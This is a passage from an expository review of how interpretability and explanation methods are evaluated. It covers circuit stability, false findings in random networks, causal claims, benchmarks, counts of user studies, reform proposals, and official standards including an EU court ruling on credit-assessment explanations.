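Sun calls the full list of these values a soft circuit. Sun divides the task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit for each, and uses Spearman's correlation to compare how the soft circuits rank the edges. Suppose a network has three edges, with importances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on one subtask and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on another. Both subtasks rank the first edge highest but disagree about the order of the other two, so the correlation is 0.5. A model is circuit-stable on the task if, for every chosen way of dividing the task, the average correlation between two random subtasks exceeds a set threshold.

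Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. With a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, as if the model treated them as different tasks. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

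A circuit found on one kind of addition may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model does another. The extent of the difference depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks fell into one family, which suggests that they share some components, but as the threshold approached 1 each subtask became its own family. Sun also points out that two different soft circuits may implement the same algorithm, so an explanation of the algorithm could apply to both even though their edges differ.

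A second experiment tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value, but the model used measurably different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and its performance fell by 40% when brackets were present. Different circuits are desirable where brackets can change an expression's value, and the model's performance was steadier in those cases. Unstable circuits are therefore a warning sign only if someone already knows that the model should handle the subtasks alike.

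Sun's results connect unstable circuits with unreliable performance, but they come from a few small models, and Sun says only that the link may be causal. Sun compares subtasks within a model and doesn't test whether a circuit found in one model exists in another.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Some findings fail to carry over because they were never true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested many small regions without allowing for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 regions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about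 50 will appear to respond by chance.

The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random parameters. This network had learned nothing about language, yet when it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this with some success.

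Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but the problem with the probe is harder to fix. A random network scrambles the words it receives without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still learn that "terrible" indicates a bad review. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network has computed anything with it.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism, and to accept a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. The 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps used the same idea. Twenty random networks can be enough for the comparison, because the smallest possible *p*-value with *B* random networks is 1/(*B* + 1), which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 when *B* is 20.

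Passing this test doesn't guarantee that an explanation will carry over to other cases, because several incompatible explanations can fit the trained network equally well. Imagine that a bank's language model refuses an application if either of two components detects unemployment, one from the employment field and the other from the applicant's letter. If every test application gives the same information in both places, one researcher could show that the first component is enough to cause a refusal and call it the mechanism, and another could do the same for the second. Both explanations fit the test data, but only the second predicts a refusal for an applicant who mentions losing her job only in her letter.

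Statisticians say that an explanation is not identifiable when the evidence can't single it out. Applications in which the field and the letter conflict would help these two researchers, but more applications like the ones they already have wouldn't. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends querying the model in more varied ways when using methods that study causes. For methods such as probes, where the problem is that many different fits are possible, it recommends allowing only simpler explanations.

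The paper argues that most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, and it cites exhaustive studies of toy networks in which researchers found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour. Its evidence shows that many methods produce false or ambiguous findings, but it doesn't measure how common these are in published work on large trained models.

### What a claim has to specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what a researcher must state before anyone can tell whether a finding should carry over. Suppose the researcher finds a steering vector that makes the bank's language model refuse more applications. A complete claim would specify:

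- The quantity, which they call the estimand. This might be the average change in the refusal rate across personal-loan applications.
- The class of interventions, such as adding vectors of a certain strength at a certain layer.
- The equivalent alternatives, meaning the other explanations that the same evidence can't rule out. Several different vectors might raise refusals by the same amount.

The evidence supports only the claim that adding the vector changes refusals on the applications tested, not that the vector is how the model represents unemployment. The vector may mix unemployment with other concepts, or push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. In either case, its effect could easily disappear on mortgage applications.

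Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is about association, for example that certain activations accompany refusals. The next is about the effect of an intervention, such as adding the vector. The highest is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

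In a check of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence that the wording is ambiguous than that the findings are wrong.

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations equally well with units that mean different things. Suppose one represents sounds with two numbers, *u* for speech and *v* for music. A second could store *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* instead. It could recover *u* and *v* exactly, so it would reconstruct the activations just as well, but neither of its units would correspond to speech or to music. Requiring few units to be active favours some solutions but doesn't guarantee that only one remains. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that the concepts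 can be recovered if they vary separately in the data. If speech and music always occurred together, no method could separate them.

Causal inference also has a theory, called transportability, of when an effect measured in one population applies to another. Suppose adding the steering vector raises refusals by 30 percentage points among unemployed applicants and by 10 among employed ones. If 20% of personal-loan applicants are unemployed, the average effect is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. If 60% of emergency-loan applicants are unemployed, the researcher can predict an average effect of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points without running the experiment. The prediction is sound only if the effect within each group is the same for both kinds of loan. In that case, the average is higher for emergency loans only because more of the applicants are unemployed, so the difference wouldn't count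 as a failure to generalise.

Researchers who favour a pragmatic approach would skip the theory, choose a test task that resembles the real one, and keep whichever methods do well on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They cite probes that became unreliable when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

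The cited failures are real cases of findings that didn't carry over, but a pragmatist could have discovered them without causal theory, by testing on more varied data. The theory would be useful if it could predict, before anyone runs the test, which edits will still work after rephrasing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list this among their open research questions.

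## Whether a common standard for explanations is possible

People who ask for a common standard for explanations may want any of four things.

| Kind of standard | What the bank would get from it |
|---|---|
| One score | A number for every explanation, with the highest number best for every use |
| A list of properties | Agreed definitions of qualities such as faithfulness and stability, but no rule for weighing them |
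| A test procedure | The same models, data and tasks for every method, so that results are comparable |
| A reporting rule | A statement from a method's developers of what its explanations are for and how they tested them |

Most arguments that a standard is impossible are really arguments against a single score, and they have little force against the other three.

### The case against a single score

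The argument against a common standard is that people use explanations for different purposes, and the properties that serve one purpose conflict with those that serve another. If both claims are true, no ranking of explanations can hold for every use.

There is good evidence that people's needs differ, even within one profession. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, studied sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images with help from a model that compares each image with learned prototypes. Some sonographers found the explanations useful and others did not. Nicolson concluded that explanations can lower both trust and performance when they don't match how users make decisions. Experience with interpretability also matters. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports that ProtoPNet came first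 overall in the online survey of heat maps for animal photographs, but that respondents who had never used interpretability methods preferred one of the other methods.

Different purposes alone don't rule out a single ranking of explanations. Cooks use knives for many things, and a sharp knife is better than a blunt one for nearly all of them. The argument also needs the second premise, that the properties useful for different purposes conflict.

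Suppose the bank has two explanations of its whole loan model. One is a rule with three conditions and a fidelity of 0.80. The other is a list of rules with 60 conditions and a fidelity of 0.98. If we give them 0.9 and 0.3 for simplicity, we can combine the two properties into one score:

score = *w* × fidelity + (1 − *w*) × simplicity

The short rule scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.85 to 0.64), but the long list scores higher when *w* is 0.9 (0.91 to 0.81), and the order changes at about 0.77. A loan officer with a customer at her desk would want a low *w*, while an auditor with a week to work would want a high one. The formula produces a single score, but people who disagreed about which explanation was better will now disagree about what *w* should be.

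Better methods could reduce some of these conflicts, for example by finding a short rule with higher fidelity. They can't remove every conflict, because mathematicians have proved that completeness and one kind of stability are incompatible even for linear models.

The argument therefore succeeds, but it rules out less than people often assume. A third explanation with 80 conditions and a fidelity of 0.75 would be worse than both of the others on both properties, so it would score lower than them for any choice of *w*. Faithfulness is also close to a minimum requirement for every use. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases, and the exception they mention is a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

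Machine learning has no single score for models either. A bank that worries about bad debts and a bank that worries about losing customers may rank the same two credit models differently, because they weigh each kind of error differently. Both banks can still evaluate the models.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that research on fairness and privacy grew rapidly after researchers formalised their criteria, and they offer this as an example for interpretability to follow. But fairness researchers never agreed on one measure, and some of their measures conflict, so their success is an argument for having several precise criteria.

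### A shared list of properties

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) propose the most ambitious list in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. It has twelve properties that an explanation can have to a greater or lesser degree, including correctness (their name for faithfulness), completeness and compactness. They propose these instead of treating interpretability as something a model or method either has or lacks. With the list, readers can see that a developer who reports only compactness has left out the other eleven properties, and users can look for the properties that matter to them.

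Agreeing on definitions is harder than agreeing on names. "Completeness" already has at least three meanings. For a feature-attribution method, it usually means that the scores add up to a fixed total. For a ranking of features, it can mean that the ranking has no ties. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it to mean that an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. In their example, a heat map correctly highlights a breast lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map gives her no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. The explanation would be incomplete in this third sense even if the pixel scores added up to the required total. A shared vocabulary would at least stop people from comparing results on different properties with the same name.

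Doshi-Velez and Kim give a reason to doubt that anyone could write a final list. They argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a model, a problem the paper calls incompleteness. Software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works. But a bank can't list every way a lending model might treat people unfairly.

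Setting a standard for explanations is awkward because it is easiest to specify exactly what an explanation should reveal when a direct test would do instead. This doesn't rule out a standard, since a bank can plant defects in models and count how many its engineers find, without first listing every defect that a real model might have.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the best-known scheme for test procedures. It sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use.

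| Level | Who takes part | How the bank could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real job | Loan officers review applications with and without explanations, and the bank counts the mistakes they catch |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's decision on an invented applicant |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts the conditions in each rule |

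At the application-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a method with explanations written by people. Suppose a computer-generated explanation helps loan officers catch five more mistakes per hundred applications. The method looks less useful if a short note from a colleague helps them catch fifteen more.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" suggests three human-grounded tests. Participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Choosing between explanations measures how plausible they seem, but someone who predicts the model's output correctly, even when the model is wrong, has probably understood something about the model.

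Functionally-grounded tests require few resources, but they rely on substitutes such as the length of a rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the substitute works. They also accept them for methods at an early stage and when experiments on people would be unethical. Most researchers have not tested their substitutes with people. Functionally-grounded tests now dominate the literature, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*.

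Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a way to predict when success in one case should carry over to another. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance in each cell. Software could then look for hidden factors that make some tasks alike, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Researchers could use these factors to predict which methods to try on a new task.

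They guessed that those factors might include whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time she has, how expert she is, and what the problem specification leaves out. On this view, preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive language on social media may be similar tasks, because both call for a quick decision about one case. Someone studying a large genetic data set has hours or days and wants general patterns, so a method that works at the bedside may be useless to her.

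If this idea worked, researchers could judge whether a method was likely to transfer from personal loans to mortgages without agreeing on a definition of "explanation". But the table would be expensive to fill. With 20 tasks and 16 methods, it would have 320 cells, and testing each cell with 30 experts would require 9,600 participants. The software could estimate some of the empty cells, but it would need many real results to start from. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge the expense and suggest first testing their guesses about the hidden factors on simplified tasks.

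### What benchmarks treat as the right answer

A benchmark runs every method on the same models and data. Its designers have to decide what counts as a good result, and their choice can determine which method ranks first.

*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) is a simple example. The software applies LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE to data on criminal defendants, incomes and loans. It scores the explanations for fidelity, sparsity (how few features they use) and stability. All three scores can be computed without knowing what the model relies on. The surrogate that used postcode in place of ethnic group would score well on all three, because it agreed with the bank's model on 94 of 100 applicants, used a single feature, and would give nearly any two similar people the same explanation.

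Some tests in OpenXAI, a benchmark released in 2022, have a known right answer. They use logistic regression models, whose coefficients anyone can read, and check whether a method ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients. This favours the plain gradient, which for logistic regression is proportional to the coefficients. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input can score lower even when its explanation is correct, because it measures something other than the coefficients. The lower score is justified only if the user wants to know about the coefficients.

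Mechanistic benchmarks have mostly used interventions to define the right answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task and whether it can find where a model stores a particular intermediate value. In the second test, researchers replace the part that supposedly holds the value and check whether the output changes as predicted. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better on this test than ordinary neurons, and a method trained with labelled examples did best. Without comparisons to simple alternatives, researchers could hardly discover that a popular tool adds nothing.

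SAEBench, also from 2025, compares sparse autoencoders with each other on eight measures, some involving practical tasks such as removing knowledge from a model. It tested more than 200 autoencoders and found that better scores on the usual substitute measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. This supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's warning about using substitutes before anyone has validated them.

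*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that produces both feature attributions and concept-based explanations for language models. It has two faithfulness metrics for attributions, which measure how the output changes as important words are added or removed. It has seven separate metrics for concept-based explanations, which cover properties such as sparsity, stability and general usefulness. A user can compare two attribution methods, or two ways of finding concepts, but the library has no common scale for comparing an attribution with a concept-based explanation.

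Benchmarks with a known right answer rely on a simple model or on something researchers planted in a complicated one, so researchers still have to show that the results transfer to ordinary models such as the bank's. AuditBench showed that changing only a model's training can change the results.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new interpretability method. About one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few convincing-looking examples that the researchers chose. About one in five included a study with users.

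Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in a more recent count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted only 128 that had tested explanations on people.

| Count | Papers | Share with tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | about 20% |
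| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a large database, over about a decade | 0.7% |

The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for "human" or "user" next to a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", and read only the 253 papers that matched. Their list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 participants" would have counted as untested unless its title or abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. So would a paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

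Their total also counts every non-review paper with "XAI" in the title or abstract, so it probably includes many that applied an existing method without claiming to improve it. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed nine-tenths of the human studies, the true share would be only 7%. The other two counts suggest that the error may well be that large. For papers that present new methods at leading conferences, a figure between 10% and 20% is more believable. Those two counts used different conferences and selected papers differently, so the drop from 20% to 11% isn't evidence of a decline.

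After removing 16 off-topic papers from those they read, Suh and colleagues had 237 left, all with wording that suggested tests on people. However, 109 of these (46%) included no such test. Some developers argued that their method was explainable by design, and others only compared their method's output with labels that people had written earlier.

The tests were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers with a human evaluation didn't report how many people took part, and several used only two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Others compared their method with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Requiring every paper to include a user study would do little good if studies like these met the requirement.

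Some researchers doubt that explanations need testing on people, and Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. User studies are expensive and hard to replicate, and often depend on poorly paid online workers. Participants also favour explanations that match their expectations, which puts methods that show what a network really does at a disadvantage. If a heat map for a picture of a wolf highlights the snow, a participant can't tell whether the network has learned to rely on snow or the explanation method has failed.

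These are good objections to asking people which explanation looks best, but much weaker objections to asking people to use an explanation for a task. An engineer who uses the heat map to find a planted reliance on snow has succeeded whether or not she liked the map. Moshkovitz and colleagues draw the same distinction and want studies to measure task performance instead of satisfaction or perceived faithfulness.

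Even a well-chosen task needs careful design. Before the survey of animal photographs, a pilot study showed that the differing styles of the three methods' heat maps confused respondents. The student who ran the survey redrew all the maps in one style. Without this change, the survey might have measured only which colours people liked.

### Three proposals for reform

Some researchers would like the field to treat interpretability methods as diagnostic tools. Doctors use an X-ray to find a broken bone and a heart monitor to find an irregular beat, but they don't expect either to explain a patient's health. Similarly, a bank would start with a narrow question, such as whether its loan model relies on postcodes when it could use income, rather than a broad goal like "debugging" or "trust". It would then look for a method that had answered similar questions before, and check whether something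 simpler, such as looking at the model's least confident decisions, worked just as well.

Measuring how well a method explains a model may be impossible, so Nicolson similarly proposes measuring how useful it is for a stated purpose and kind of user, such as an engineer debugging a model, a clinician making a diagnosis or a patient reading an automated report. This makes standards much easier to write. But the bank has to know what question to ask, so a collection of narrow diagnostics could miss a defect nobody thought of.

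Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose a standard for claims. They hope that interpretability can become a way of evaluating models, alongside tests of what the models do. For that, they argue, its claims must have three qualities:

- Falsifiable: some test could prove the claim wrong. Engineers need this to fix a known fault, since they have to know whether they have found its cause.
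- Reproducible: the claim holds across repeated runs and on inputs unlike those that suggested it. Auditors need this to detect bad reasoning behind correct answers.
- Predictive: the claim says which future inputs will cause trouble.

Their example of reproducibility is a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must have a gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the translation masculine. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, which would mean the model only uses the gender given in the sentence. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly. To tell them apart, the researcher has to test the neuron on sentences about men who aren't doctors and doctors who aren't men.

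Lee and colleagues think many current mechanistic claims fail these requirements. Changing one feature in a model often alters several behaviours. The same change can affect similar inputs differently, and several features may seem to control one behaviour, with no way to tell which is the real cause. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature associated with refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

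They also describe a success with some image models that first predict concepts chosen by medical experts, such as particular signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then use these to make a diagnosis. Experts greatly improved the diagnoses by correcting the predicted concepts. But the experts had to choose the concepts in advance, and a list made for knee arthritis is little help in diagnosing another disease.

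Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a reporting rule, in the form of a checklist for papers:

1. Does the paper define its goal precisely, for a stated use and user?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete application, and not just a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the method on people in the intended setting?

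They don't expect every paper to meet all five criteria, but they cite earlier work that met each one. For the last criterion, they accept a substitute they call task-grounded evaluation. Researchers would first show that an automatic metric predicts how well people perform a particular task, and could then use the metric in place of further studies.

For example, suppose engineers try four methods and find 14, 11, 9 and 6 of 20 planted bugs. If deletion scores rank the methods in the same order, the bank might use those scores to screen a fifth method, but it should do so cautiously, because a random ranking of four methods would match one time in 24. The result would also apply only to debugging. In the hate speech experiments, faithfulness scores had no clear link to how well a method detected social bias, so deletion scores would have been a poor guide for a bank choosing fairness tools.

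The three proposals are compatible, and none of them relies on a single overall score. They differ most on the role of people. Lee and colleagues could accept a description of a circuit that correctly predicted a model's failures, even if only a computer could use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues would see little value in such a description as an explanation until it helped someone do something. The choice depends on what the bank wants. It needs to understand the circuit if it has to justify a refusal to a customer, but not if it only wants a warning before the model fails.

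### Cost, gaming and premature rules

The most practical objection to stricter standards is the time and money they would require. Loan officers and doctors are busy, and a requirement to test every method on them could stop small research groups from publishing. Simplified tasks and validated metrics reduce the burden, but someone still has to run the studies that validate the metric and repeat them for each new kind of task. These studies would be easier to justify if many groups shared the results, as they would with a common benchmark. It is also reasonable to ask for less evidence from a paper that presents an early idea than from a company that sells a tool to hospitals.

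Gaming is a bigger danger for automatic metrics than for reporting rules. Nauta and colleagues see great promise in adding measures of explanation quality to a model's training, to optimise accuracy and interpretability together. But training a model to score well on a metric may make the metric less informative, as happened with attention in the hate speech experiments. Nauta and colleagues also cite a warning that it is unethical to optimise explanations in ways that hide undesirable attributes.

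One remedy is to keep the test separate from the training. An auditor could use a metric that the developer had not optimised, or plant defects and keep them secret until the test is over. Neither precaution is possible if a standard names a single metric that everybody knows in advance. This is another argument against a single score, and it would apply even if everyone had the same purpose.

A standard might also fix criteria too early. If researchers had agreed in 2018 on a compulsory test for explanations, they would probably have designed it for classifiers and saliency maps. The test would have suited much of the later work on language models badly, and reviewers might have rejected good papers for failing it.

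The danger is real for a compulsory benchmark, but much smaller for a reporting rule. The checklist includes no particular metric or type of explanation, and Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly reject a universal benchmark because tasks and users vary so much. Benchmark developers can also replace their tests when methods change. A legal rule is harder to revise, which may be one reason official bodies have so far avoided technical detail.

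### What official texts require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Its explanations should be understandable to the people who receive them and correctly reflect how it reached its output. It should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

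The middle two principles amount to comprehensibility and faithfulness, so the institute endorses a short list of properties. It doesn't set a minimum level or prescribe a test for either, and it leaves organisations to decide what to do when the two conflict.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in 2025. It describes methods that organisations can use to meet the needs of different groups and gives guidance on which methods suit which aims. A bank could use it to shortlist methods, but because it is guidance, the bank couldn't cite it as proof that a particular explanation is good enough.

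The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to defining an adequate explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court had to decide what that phrase means.

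The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

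The words "actually applied" appear to require that explanations be faithful to the model. A bank that fitted a surrogate to its loan model and gave customers the surrogate's reasons could break the rule whenever the two models reached the same decision in different ways. The court's suggestion about different data is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

The ruling still leaves the bank a lot of choice. It could tell our 22-year-old that asking for less would have got her a loan, or that having a job would have, and either answer might satisfy a court. The ruling also doesn't specify how to check that an explanation reflects the procedure the bank used. If a company refuses to disclose details because they are trade secrets, it must show them to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Even with access to the model, the court or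 authority would still have to choose its own test of faithfulness.
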